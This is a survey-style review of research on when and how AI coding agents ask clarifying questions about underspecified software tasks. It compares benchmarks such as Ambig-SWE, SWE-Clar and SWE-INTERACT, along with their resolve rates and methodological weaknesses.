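When a request concerns a single function, usually only the user can supply missing details. An agent that changes existing software can also search the repository (the project's files and their history), read the tests, and run the program. It can find some of the missing details this way without the user's help, so asking a question is only one of many possible actions.

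Vijayvargiya and colleagues shortened a set of issues for Ambig-SWE, including one from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. According to the shortened issue, the InheritDocstrings code fails to handle properties because it checks only for functions. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where this code was in the repository, and the simulated user gave a file path that the agent could have found by searching for the name. DeepSeek-V2 asked what InheritDocstrings was for and how it worked, which it could have learned by reading the code. Haiku also asked what exactly went wrong, which was a better question for a user.

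Other researchers have agents direct their questions at the repository instead of the user. *Know Before Fix* (2026) has a model write a fixed number of questions about the codebase, ordered by importance, before it tries to fix an issue. The example question in the prompt is about how the authentication system validates user credentials. *RepoMAS* (2026) introduces a benchmark, ProgSpec, in which agents have no user to ask and must recover missing requirements by reasoning or running code. Neither approach can recover a preference that the user has never written down.

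Reading files is harmless, but other ways of finding things out can do damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on DevOps tasks, which involve running and maintaining live systems, and varies how clearly the instructions state the goal and the target. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target unclear, and cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect. An agent can try out a guess in a sandbox and undo it, but it should ask before trying one on a live server.

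### Full issues, short issues and questions

Ambig-SWE (Vijayvargiya et al., ICLR 2026) measures how much an agent gains from asking questions when it can also explore the repository. GPT-4o summarized the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, with instructions to make the summaries too abstract for a coding agent to solve the issues from them. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original words and less than 9% of the names and other specific terms.

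Each agent ran in OpenHands under three conditions:

- **Full:** the agent gets the complete issue and can't ask questions.
- **Hidden:** the agent gets the summary and can't ask questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent gets the summary and may send up to three messages to a simulated user who has the complete issue.

The full condition and the simulated user's information also include the developers' discussion of the issue. That discussion can contain details that no one could know from the issue alone, like the exact warning text for the scikit-learn issue that OpenAI dropped. This makes the full condition somewhat easier than a normal SWE-bench run.

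The table shows how the agents did when they could ask questions. The shares in the third column are from Vijayvargiya and colleagues. The resolve rates are approximate, and most are averages of the rates they report for issues with and without file locations. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Resolve rate with questions | Share of full-issue rate | Implied full-issue rate |
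|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 62% | 89% | 69% |
| Qwen 3 Coder (2025) | 55% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (2024) | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 (2024) | 27% | 80% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 7% | 59% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 5% | 54% | 9% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, Vijayvargiya and colleagues give rates of 46% and 41.8% for Qwen 3 Coder and Claude Sonnet 4. These can't be averages over the same issues, because both models did better than that with and without file locations.)

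All six models resolved significantly more issues with questions than without, but significantly fewer than with the full issue. The first version of the paper, *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), attributes the largest relative gain, the 74% in the paper's abstract, to Claude Haiku 3.5. Its share of issues resolved rose from about 15% to about 27%.

The share of full-issue performance overstates how much questions helped, because it includes issues that the agent would have resolved without them. Haiku reached about 46% of its full-issue rate without questions and 80% with them, so its questions closed roughly 63% of the gap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues at one point incorrectly describe the 80% as a share of the gap.

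DeepSeek-V2's questions helped it very little. When it didn't get file locations, it resolved a smaller share of issues than in the hidden condition, so the locations alone could explain its whole gain from asking.

Better coding models benefit less from being given file locations. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 22 points higher on issues with file locations than on issues without them, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 6 points higher. Qwen 3 Coder scored 3 points lower with them. In its logs, it accepted the file path from the user, then ran its usual search until it found the same file.

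Claude Sonnet 4 compensated for missing information by exploring more of the codebase and attempting several solutions. This made the hidden condition so expensive that Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran it on only 100 issues. Qwen 3 Coder relied more on recall. In an issue about two-digit years in web dates, it recalled internet and operating system standards, concluded that the existing cutoff year was wrong, and wrote a correct fix. This may reflect broad knowledge of software standards, but the model could also have seen the solution in training.

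### Why compulsory questions prove less

In the interaction condition, the prompt told the agent that the user was holding back helpful details and made asking about them the first step, so the agent did not have to notice that anything was missing. Without such a prompt, the models almost never asked. The results therefore show how well a model can use answers when it is told to ask, but they are weak evidence of what a user would gain from the same model in ordinary use.

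Even with this prompt, Qwen 3 Coder often skipped the questions and started on the fix, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave it an extra phase in which it could only ask questions. They also allowed Qwen 3 Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 up to 100 steps per issue, compared with 30 for the older models, so the table isn't a fair ranking of models. Comparing conditions for the same model is sounder because each model kept its step limit, although the extra phase also changed the procedure for Qwen.

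The prompt also told agents to ask questions before looking at the repository. A developer would more likely look first, and asking first encourages questions that a quick search would have answered.

### When the agent can choose whether to ask

A separate experiment tested whether agents ask at the right times. Each agent received either a complete issue or a summary, and could choose whether to ask questions. The prompt had three versions. The neutral version told the agent to ask if something was unclear, and the moderate version told it to check carefully for missing details first. The strong version told it that its success depended on having all relevant details and that even minor ambiguities could matter.

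The cells show how often each model asked about complete issues and about summaries. An ideal agent would score 0% / 100%.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 56% | 10% / 58% | 3% / 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 19% | 24% / 91% | 36% / 90% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 3% | 2% / 10% | 6% / 34% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% / 69% | 8% / 17% | 4% / 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 43% | 95% / 91% | 93% / 94% |
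| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 made the right choice 89% of the time with the strong prompt, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached 84% with the moderate one. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, so it was right 50% of the time. Llama did no better, although it asked about nearly everything under the stronger prompts.

Encouraging the models to ask questions had no consistent effect. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked about many more summaries, but also about a third of the complete issues. DeepSeek-V2 asked less often as the encouragement got stronger, for no obvious reason. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both summaries and complete issues under the strong prompt. Developers can't assume that wording tuned for one model will work for another.

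This test should have been easy, because the summaries were so much shorter and vaguer than the originals that a model could have told them apart by length alone. Real requests, by contrast, tend to state some details clearly and omit others.

However, the test was unfair to agents that read before they ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns, reasoning that models rarely recover if they don't engage early. An agent that spent ten steps in the code, found a real gap and then asked about it would count as having missed it. Some gaps become apparent only during the work, as in HiL-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4's 56% under the neutral prompt may therefore be too low. Qwen's zeros are more believable because it was hard to make Qwen ask in the main experiment.

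### Questions about behaviour and questions about code

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also compared the questions the models asked. They describe the Claude Sonnet models as exploring the codebase first and asking only about what they could not find there, mostly how the software should behave and exactly how it failed. DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, and some of their questions were about implementation details they could have found in the code. Llama's questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, were too general to draw much information from the user.

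Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how much the agents learned by comparing two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. One embedding came from the summary, and the other came from everything the agent knew after asking its questions. A larger distance between them means that the answers added more information.

| Model | Questions per issue | Distance |
|---|---|---|
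| Qwen 3 Coder | 6.02 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.03 | 0.171 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.80 | 0.136 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.49 | 0.135 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.61 | 0.101 |

Claude Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much new information as Qwen 3 Coder with a third fewer questions. (The paper reports 50% fewer, but 50% is how many more questions Qwen asked than Claude.) The measure of information obtained gives every new piece equal weight, whether or not it helps fix the bug. Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained as much information as Claude Sonnet 3.5 by this measure but resolved 26.8% of the issues, compared with 39.6% for Sonnet.

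*Asking What Matters* (2026) gives some support to the advice to ask about behaviour. It compares questions that could be answered from the original issue with questions that could not. Those that could be answered were more often about things a user can see, such as logs, warnings and files, or asked for something the user could do right away. People who report a bug know what they saw on the screen, but many have never opened the source code.

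The evidence for exploring first is weaker. It comes from reading a selection of transcripts, in an experiment whose prompt told every agent to ask before exploring. One of the published examples doesn't fit the description well. The summary mentioned a method that fails on byte input although its counterpart handles both text and bytes. Both Claude Sonnet models asked the user which method it was, but they might have found it, Header.fromstring, by searching the repository for such pairs.

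The Claude Sonnet models were also among the best at coding in the test, so their results can't separate the effect of exploration from that of coding ability. Measuring the effect of exploration would require running one model under two prompts, one that has it ask immediately and one that has it read the repository first. Ambig-SWE doesn't include that comparison.

### A second agent that looks for gaps

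An agent fixing a bug may miss signs that it has misunderstood the request. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) uses a separate agent to look for them. A Main Agent explores the repository and edits the code, while an Intent Agent follows the record of the Main Agent's work so far and judges whether information is missing. The Intent Agent can therefore detect missing information throughout the work, using what the Main Agent finds in the files.

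Edwards and Schuster tested this on shortened SWE-bench Verified issues, using OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With two agents it resolved 69.40% of them, compared with 61.20% for a single agent, a difference of 41 issues out of 500. A revised version of *Ask or Assume?* extends the result to open-weight models. A post on a blog about OpenAI's Codex tool, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), gives more of the paper's figures:

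| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Short issue, no questions | 54.8% | – |
| Short issue, one agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Short issue, two agents | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With the short issue and no questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 78% of the rate it achieved with the full issue. This is another reason to be cautious about the 80% that older models reached with questions in Ambig-SWE. The single agent closed about 41% of the gap between the short-issue and full-issue rates, and the two agents closed about 94%.

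The single agent used the same model and could also ask questions, so the comparison holds coding ability and the option of asking constant and tests whether separating detection from coding helps. But the second agent also adds model calls, and a second look at the work might help even if neither agent asked the user anything.

The figures in the blog post make it possible to check this. The two-agent system with Claude asked questions on 68.8% of the issues. Converted into numbers of issues, the percentages come to:

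| Issues | Number | Resolved without questions | Resolved by two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent system asked | 344 | 153 | 227 |
| Two-agent system did not ask | 156 | 121 | 120 |

The second agent improved results on issues where the system asked questions and made no difference on the others, so the answers probably mattered more than having a second agent look at the work. This isn't conclusive, since the issues without questions were easier and left less room for improvement. A second agent that could comment on the work but not question the user would be a better control.

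The same numbers show that the two-agent system chose well which issues to ask about. Without questions, Claude resolved 78% of the issues that the system left alone and only 44% of the ones it asked about. Claude could probably work out the details missing from the first group by reading the code. The blog post says those issues were already clearly specified, but they had been shortened like all the rest. The figures therefore can't show how often the system would question a user whose issue was complete.

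Kimi K2.6 was much less selective than Claude. It asked questions on 87% of the issues and asked the user roughly four times as many in total, yet it resolved the same number of issues. The two-agent design evidently doesn't stop a model from asking too much.

The two designs also asked at different times. With Claude, the two-agent system asked 42% of its questions early in the work and 43% in the middle, whereas the single agent asked 44% of its questions late. A third setup, an interactive baseline, asked 97.6% of its questions early. The blog post treats late questions as a sign that the single agent found the gap only after committing to a solution. That is plausible, but the agent may also have asked late to confirm a choice it had already made. Since the two designs differed in more than timing, the results don't establish that asking in the middle is best.

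### How many failures start with the requirements

In both experiments, a model had deliberately removed information from the issues. Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, left real requests unchanged and examined where agents went wrong. Their benchmark's 163 tasks (113 bug fixes and 50 new features) come from 31 Python and Java repositories. Nobody answers questions, so the agent has to recover whatever the request leaves out from the repository.

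For each task, Zhou and colleagues listed the information a developer would need that was missing from the request. They first interviewed ten experienced engineers about what they usually have to clarify, and derived six categories from the answers. GPT-5.4 then compared each request with the change that the project's developers finally accepted, and drafted the missing points as questions and answers. Two of the researchers reviewed every question and answer. Tasks have 4.5 missing points on average.

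One request is to fix a bug in OpenRefine, a data-cleaning program, that strips spaces from the edges of values in imported TSV files (tables with columns separated by tabs) even when the user has turned trimming off. The fix must change only TSV imports and leave CSV files, which use commas, as they are, but this requirement is not stated in the request. An agent can understand the complaint and still get the task wrong by changing the shared import code for both formats.

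Zhou and colleagues ran three coding tools (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with each of six models from 2026, twice on each task. The 18 combinations resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best, OpenCode with Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%. Zhou and colleagues then used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the record of each failed run and identify the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong. The table gives the range over the 18 combinations.

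| Stage where the failure began | Share of all runs |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 24.5–46.0% |
| Planning | 5.5–17.8% |
| Writing the code | 7.4–37.4% |

Requirements and planning failures together make up 46.7% of all runs, or about two thirds of the failures. Given the range for planning, requirements alone must account for between 42% and 60% of the failures.

The rule of blaming the earliest stage pushes this number up. If an agent misses a requirement and also writes faulty code, the run counts only as a requirements failure, even though it would still have failed if the agent had been told the requirement. The judge's labels matched human reviewers' labels in 46 of 50 cases, so the rule is a bigger concern than mistakes in applying it.

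The choice of tool also changed where failures began. Codex and Claude Code, both running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, resolved about the same share of tasks (40.5% and 39.3%). But 26.4% of Codex's runs failed at requirements and 23.9% at coding, compared with 40.5% and 7.4% of Claude Code's. Some of this difference may come from how much each tool records. OpenCode's logs covered only 43.8% of the target locations in the reference plans, against 79.7% for Claude Code, yet OpenCode resolved slightly more tasks. An agent can't fix a bug without finding the right place, so OpenCode must often have found locations that its logs didn't show.

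For some of the requirements that agents missed, reading the repository more carefully would help more than asking better questions. Codex, for example, covered only 42% of the points about code structure and naming, and the same share of those about the meaning of data fields. Most users couldn't answer a question about a project's naming conventions, but the agent can usually learn them by reading neighbouring files.

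The code often can't settle the scope of a request. *LoLBench* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks in large software systems, finds that misjudged scope was the leading or joint leading cause of requirements failures for 27 agents. Plain misreading of the request played only a small part. Reading the code can still show an agent what to ask. In OpenRefine, for example, TSV and CSV imports share some code, and an agent that hasn't read it has no reason to ask whether CSV imports should change as well.

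## From answers to working software: questions before or during coding

After an agent asks a good question and gets a correct answer, it still has to write code that reflects that answer. ClarifyGPT appends the answers to the request, and Okanagan keeps them in a conversation. Other agents keep a separate record of the requirements and update it as answers arrive.

King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, built an agent that keeps such a record. Their benchmark turns the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified into conversations. The agent starts from a short request without the key details, and Llama 3.3 70B plays a user who knows the full issue but never touches the code. The agent first decides what kind of issue it has and drafts a form. For a bug, the form might have entries for the actual behaviour, the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce it. The agent marks each missing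 entry "UNKNOWN", fills it in through dialogue, and keeps the form up to date while it edits and tests the code.

The table compares the resolve rates of this agent, plain OpenHands, and the version of OpenHands that Vijayvargiya and colleagues prompted to ask questions.

| Model | Plain OpenHands | Prompted to ask | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
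| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder (30B) | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |
| Average | 32.9% | 44.1% | 46.9% |

Most of the gain came from getting the agents to ask questions. The record added about 3 points on average but made Devstral worse. Those 3 points may not come from better record-keeping, because the agent with the form usually asked for more information too.

One published dialogue shows how a form can help. The user wanted a function to accept either a set or None. Both agents asked which types it should accept, but the agent with the form also considered what should happen if the function received any other type. It proposed converting the value to a set, and the user replied that the function should raise an error. The other agent assumed that the caller would handle other types.

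The replies helped the agents resolve issues. On a sample of 50 issues, King and Flanigan replaced every reply with a message that the user was unavailable, and the resolve rate fell by anywhere from 10 points (Devstral) to 28 points (GPT-5-mini).

### Why facts in pieces can serve worse

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models do when they receive information gradually instead of all at once. They took six kinds of task from existing tests, including Python functions from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, and split each request into pieces that together contain everything in the original. The first piece gives the general goal, and a simulated user then reveals at most one more piece per turn.

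One of their examples is a school maths problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know when he will have 60. If the model is given the melting rate last, it can already have worked out an answer of three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and the pile grows by only 12. A model given all the facts at the start has no earlier answer to correct.

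The 15 models averaged 90% with complete requests and 65% when the same facts came in pieces. Their scores fell even in two-turn conversations. The models' best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same task grew a lot. Laban and Hayashi attribute this to the models writing overly long replies, proposing complete solutions before they have the facts, filling the gaps with wrong assumptions, and then relying too heavily on their own earlier attempts. Relying on earlier attempts is a particular risk for a coding agent, because its earlier attempt remains in the project's files.

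The experiment also gave the model all the pieces at once as a list, to check that the rewording didn't cause the loss. The rules favoured the models, since they could try several times and the conversation ended as soon as one attempt was correct. However, the user revealed the facts whether or not the model asked, and nobody told the model that the first request was incomplete. The experiment therefore measures how well models use facts that arrive gradually, and an agent that asked all its questions before writing anything might avoid much of the loss.

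Newer models still do worse when they get the facts in pieces. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports this for all five of its models, though the size of the loss on code varied a lot. Models also struggle when the user's wishes change along the way. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports relative drops of up to about 30%, and on SWE-bench tasks several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls.

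### A list of answers is not yet a specification

An agent can avoid a long conversation by collecting the answers in one text, but this may be less useful than a specification written as a whole. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. In each of its 480 tasks, which cover 12 programming languages, the agent has to build a whole program that behaves like an existing open-source project. The agent starts from a request of about 276 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), whereas the full specification averages 6,764. While building the program, it can ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The user can return only stored answers, at most three per question.

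The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases, including cases passed by programs that only partly worked. No model passed every case on more than 13 of the 480 projects.

On 50 smaller projects, Peng and colleagues also gave each model the short request with every stored question and answer appended, so that it had nothing left to ask. Four of the six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, still passed fewer cases than with the full specification. GPT-5.5 had compared the two versions and judged them equivalent in content for all 50 projects. If that judgment is right, the models lost points because of how the information was arranged. A list of separate answers doesn't show which rules belong together or which rule is an exception to another. ClarifyCodeBench reports a similar but slight loss on much smaller problems.

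Another change in format had a much larger effect. The stored answers include worked examples of inputs and outputs. GLM-5.1 passed 37.4% of the test cases when it had to ask for these examples, and 61.8% when it also had them as runnable files in its workspace. Its questions covered about the same share of the hidden requirements either way (61.2% with the files and 63.8% without). Some of the gain came from the examples being among the test cases, but the model also did better on cases it had not seen. An agent might get some of this benefit by turning each answer into a test before it starts coding.

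### One hundred client projects

*SWE-Clar*, from October 2026, has agents finish asking before they build. The researchers found 122 jobs on the freelance platform Upwork with at least eight milestones, 20 messages and $4,000 in payments, and kept the 100 that they could reproduce locally and test automatically. Each project has four stages:

1. The agent receives an incomplete request and a workspace with files and data. It can look through the workspace and ask a simulated client any number of questions, but it can't write the software yet. A second model checks each reply before the agent sees it.
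2. The agent decides when it knows enough. The benchmark then freezes the conversation and everything the agent has observed.
3. One run starts from this frozen record and builds the software without contacting the client again. The project passes only if the software passes every acceptance test.
4. A separate run starts from the same record and answers questions about the requirements, 512 in all and three to seven per project. A judge model gives each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 points.

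The builder never sees the questions from the last stage, because they could reveal requirements. For example, asking which cancelled orders qualify for a refund shows that some don't.

| Model | Projects passed | Score on requirement questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
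| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

With only 100 projects, the margin of error for each pass rate is about 9 points either way, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to extract the requirements from the original conversations and to help write the questions, tests and reference solutions. Two human reviewers cross-checked the tasks, but requirements may still be easier for a model to satisfy if it phrased them itself.

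Models that scored higher on the questions generally passed more projects (the correlation is 0.89). This alone doesn't show that understanding the client caused the success, because a better model is likely to be better at both. A stronger test varies what the same model knows. The researchers did this with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash:

| Information available | Luna, projects | Luna, single requirements | Flash, projects | Flash, single requirements |
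|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial request, no questions | 6% | 37.5% | 5% | 36.0% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 82.7% | 39% | 77.8% |
| Complete requirements at the start | 75% | 93.2% | 71% | 91.1% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between no contact and complete requirements for Luna, and 52% for Flash. These gains are far larger than those in ClarifyCodeBench, where a model can often guess a deleted fact. A program for a client has to accept particular inputs and return particular outputs, so an agent that doesn't know the agreed format can fail the tests even if its logic is right. Some of the jump from 6% to 49% therefore probably comes from learning these formats.

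Luna met 82.7% of individual requirements but passed only 49% of projects, because a project passes only if all its requirements are met. If a project had five requirements, each with an independent 82.7% chance of passing, all five would pass 39% of the time (0.827⁵). The actual rate was higher because the failures were concentrated in certain projects.

### Heard, understood and still wrong

Agents in *SWE-Clar* could ask as many questions as they wanted, but they stopped early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully stated only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the initial request, depending on the model. This measure counts a requirement as undisclosed if even one clause is missing, and agents could work out some undisclosed requirements from the files. But stopping early still hurt results, since Luna scored 26 points higher when it had the complete requirements.

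Models didn't always understand a requirement, even when the client had stated it fully. They gave a wrong answer about such requirements 2.8% to 6.4% of the time and an incomplete one 2.4% to 14.9% of the time.

Some programs failed requirements that the agent had explained correctly. In one project, GPT-5.6 Luna stated that malformed historical data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should return empty results. But its program began by converting its input into a list, so an empty dictionary, which is the wrong type, became an empty list and was accepted as a valid empty history instead of causing an error. The opposite also happened. In another project, Luna's answer left out what a filter should return when nothing matches, but its program handled the case correctly.

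For every model, between 6.1% and 7.8% of the 512 requirements failed their tests despite a correct answer. These made up about a third of Luna's failures (6.1% out of 18.2%) and about two thirds of GPT-6 Astra's (7.6% out of 11.1%). As models get better at finding out what the client wants, better questions will prevent a smaller share of the remaining failures.

### Asking while the code is under way

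The same researchers tested whether agents do better if they can keep asking questions during development. In the alternative workflow, the agent could switch between asking questions and coding, and it kept its existing code as it learned more.

| Model | Projects passed, questions first | Projects passed, questions throughout | Requirement score, questions first | Requirement score, questions throughout |
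|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 26% | 71.8% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 13% | 73.2% | 50.9% |

The difference between the two conditions is unlikely to be due to chance. Luna passed 30 projects when it asked before coding but not when it could ask throughout, and 7 when it could ask throughout but not when it asked before coding. For Flash, the numbers were 29 and 3.

*SWE-Clar* hypothesizes that new answers keep overturning the agent's earlier decisions until it confuses old assumptions with current requirements. The lower requirement scores fit this hypothesis, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that the agents asked fewer questions. The standard workflow includes a phase in which the agent can only look and ask. Without that phase, it can start coding immediately and put off its questions, as Qwen 3 Coder often did in Ambig-SWE. Comparing the number of questions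 and the share of requirements disclosed in the two workflows would help separate these explanations, but the published comparison gives only the scores.

An agent that can ask questions at any point can still ask them all at the start, so this freedom can't hurt an agent that uses it well. The experiment shows that these two models used it badly. Both are smaller models, and the researchers did not run the comparison with GPT-6 Astra or either Claude model.

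### How much a late answer is worth

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prevented agents from asking questions so that they could study timing separately from the ability to ask. They removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it in a message at a fixed point in the work. The 10% point, for example, came after a tenth of the actions that the same model needed on average with the complete request.

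The coding tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. The missing information was the goal (what to deliver), a constraint (such as a rule or threshold), an input (which data to use) or context (knowledge of the field). The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | In the request |
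|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Context | 75% | 92% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 92% | 67% |

For coding, the table shows that every kind of information was better than none, even when agents received it at the 70% or 90% point. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which states that information supplied after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than if they had never received it. The abstract's claim better fits a different set of tasks, in which agents use online tools in short runs of 6 to 20 actions. On those tasks, agents that received information about inputs at the 90% point succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% for agents that never received it.

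Early answers still helped more. Weighted by the number of cases, the coding success rate was roughly 89% when the information arrived at 10%, 74% when it arrived at 90% and 58% without it, so even very late information gave about half the benefit of early information. These figures are rough because there were only 18 altered coding tasks, run with three models. The context row has just 12 cases, which is presumably why agents with the complete request seem to do worse there than agents with a gap. Some tasks also took only one action, so all five points coincided.

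These results are compatible with *SWE-Clar*, where late answers were also better than none. Luna passed 6% of the projects when it asked no questions, 26% when it asked them throughout and 49% when it asked them first. But Gulati and colleagues supplied one correct fact at a set time, whereas an agent in SWE-Clar has to come up with its own questions and fit many answers together. The extra loss in SWE-Clar probably comes more from those two tasks than from lateness alone.

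Agents that can choose when to ask questions tend to ask fairly late. Gulati and colleagues let three models ask freely in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### When the user comments on unfinished work

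Real users also look at what the agent has built and object to it. According to a study of recorded coding sessions cited by King and Flanigan, users corrected or rejected the agent's output 44% of the time, while agents asked for clarification only 1–2% of the time.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) models its simulated user on the most common kind of user in those sessions, an experienced developer who writes short messages and cares about exact details. It adapts 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks. The simulated user begins with a vague request and comments on the agent's plan. After each version, the user inspects the code and adds requirements, usually one at a time. *SWE-INTERACT* then applies the original benchmark's checks to the final code.

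| Model | Complete request | Requirements revealed gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The success rates of the two best models fell by about half, although their final code addressed more than 90% of the goals on average. GPT-5.5 then labelled the causes of failure in 287 runs. About a third of the labels were for technical mistakes in requirements that the agent had interpreted correctly, and another third were for requirements that it had received but failed to retain. Another 12% were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, so the benchmark caused part of the drop.

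Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a more generic user, who gave the requirements in about half as many messages. Opus resolved 29.3% of the tasks with this user and 22.7% with the demanding one, a difference of only five tasks. It resolved 50.7% when given complete requests. Putting the feedback in fewer messages may help a little, but it doesn't make up for the missing specification.

Each new request can also break something that already worked. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models worked on 542 tasks over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it. The losses were concentrated in requests to handle errors or accept a wider range of inputs. An agent could catch many of these losses by writing tests for each requirement and rerunning them after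 every change.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to real conversations in *SWE-Together*. From 11,260 recorded sessions, they rebuilt 109 tasks for which they could recover the code, the user's goal and the outcome. Their simulated user follows the original user's wishes and speaks only when the new agent's work calls for it. For example, if the original user complained about a missing check, the simulated user stays silent if the new agent has already added it. Four human judges tried to tell simulated users from real ones and did no better than chance.

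Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate, 63% of runs, and needed the fewest corrections, 1.38 per task, compared with 2.17 for the weakest model, MiniMax-2.7. Across seven models, the correlation between success and corrections was −0.92. This correlation would be expected when the user comments only if something is wrong, so it doesn't show whether the corrections improved the code. Wu and colleagues did not run the same tasks with complete requests, so their success rates can't be compared with the drop in SWE-Interact.

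Across these benchmarks, an agent that learns more requirements doesn't necessarily write better software. In ICAE-Bench, raising GLM-5.1's limit from 8 questions to 24 increased the share of hidden requirements it uncovered from 57.9% to 71.4%. Its test pass rate rose from 22.9% with a limit of 8 to 37.4% with 16, but fell to 34.4% with 24. GPT-5.5 uncovered slightly more requirements in the OpenHands scaffold than in Claude Code, but its pass rate was 31.5% instead of 53.3%, so the scaffold mattered far more than the extra requirements.

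Benchmark results differ on whether the models that program best also work best with a user. In SWE-Together, they did. In Dialogue-SWEBench, GPT-5-mini did as well as the larger GPT-5, partly because GPT-5 asked many unnecessary questions. In one dialogue, GPT-5 sent a long list of questions, and the user answered only two. It did not repeat an unanswered question about invalid input, and its program ignored such input instead of reporting an error.

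None of the four benchmarks compares asking questions before coding with asking them throughout on the same tasks, so they neither confirm nor contradict the timing experiment in *SWE-Clar*.

### Requirements that the user doesn't know yet

Asking everything first works only if the client already knows the answers. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. But the shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation got lost, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. The owner couldn't have mentioned this in reply to a question, because they find out only when customers complain.

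Their benchmark has 64 tasks of this kind. The agent can discover every requirement from the code, the records or its own experiments. After each failed delivery, the simulated user reports what went wrong in practice. The success rates of eight frontier models were 53 to 67 points lower with the user's partial request than with a full specification, and the user's reports over four deliveries did not close the gap. Many agents fixed the incident the user reported but missed the rule behind it.

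Such gaps seem to be common. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions and found that 56% of the initial requests lacked something that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project. Most of the others had to come from the user, who perhaps couldn't have stated some of them before seeing a first result. *SWE-Clar* can't measure this benefit of staying in contact with the user, because its client already knows every requirement.

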